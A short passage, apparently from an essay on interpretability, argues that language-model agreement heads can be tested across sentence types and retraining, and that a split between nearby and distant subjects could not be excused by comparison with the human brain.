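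Models, however, deserve less benefit of the doubt, because researchers can test whether each agreement head works in every kind of sentence and whether the two change together when the model is retrained. If one head turned out to handle nearby subjects and the other distant ones, researchers could not defend the model by comparing it to the brain, because nobody has shown that people divide the rule that way.
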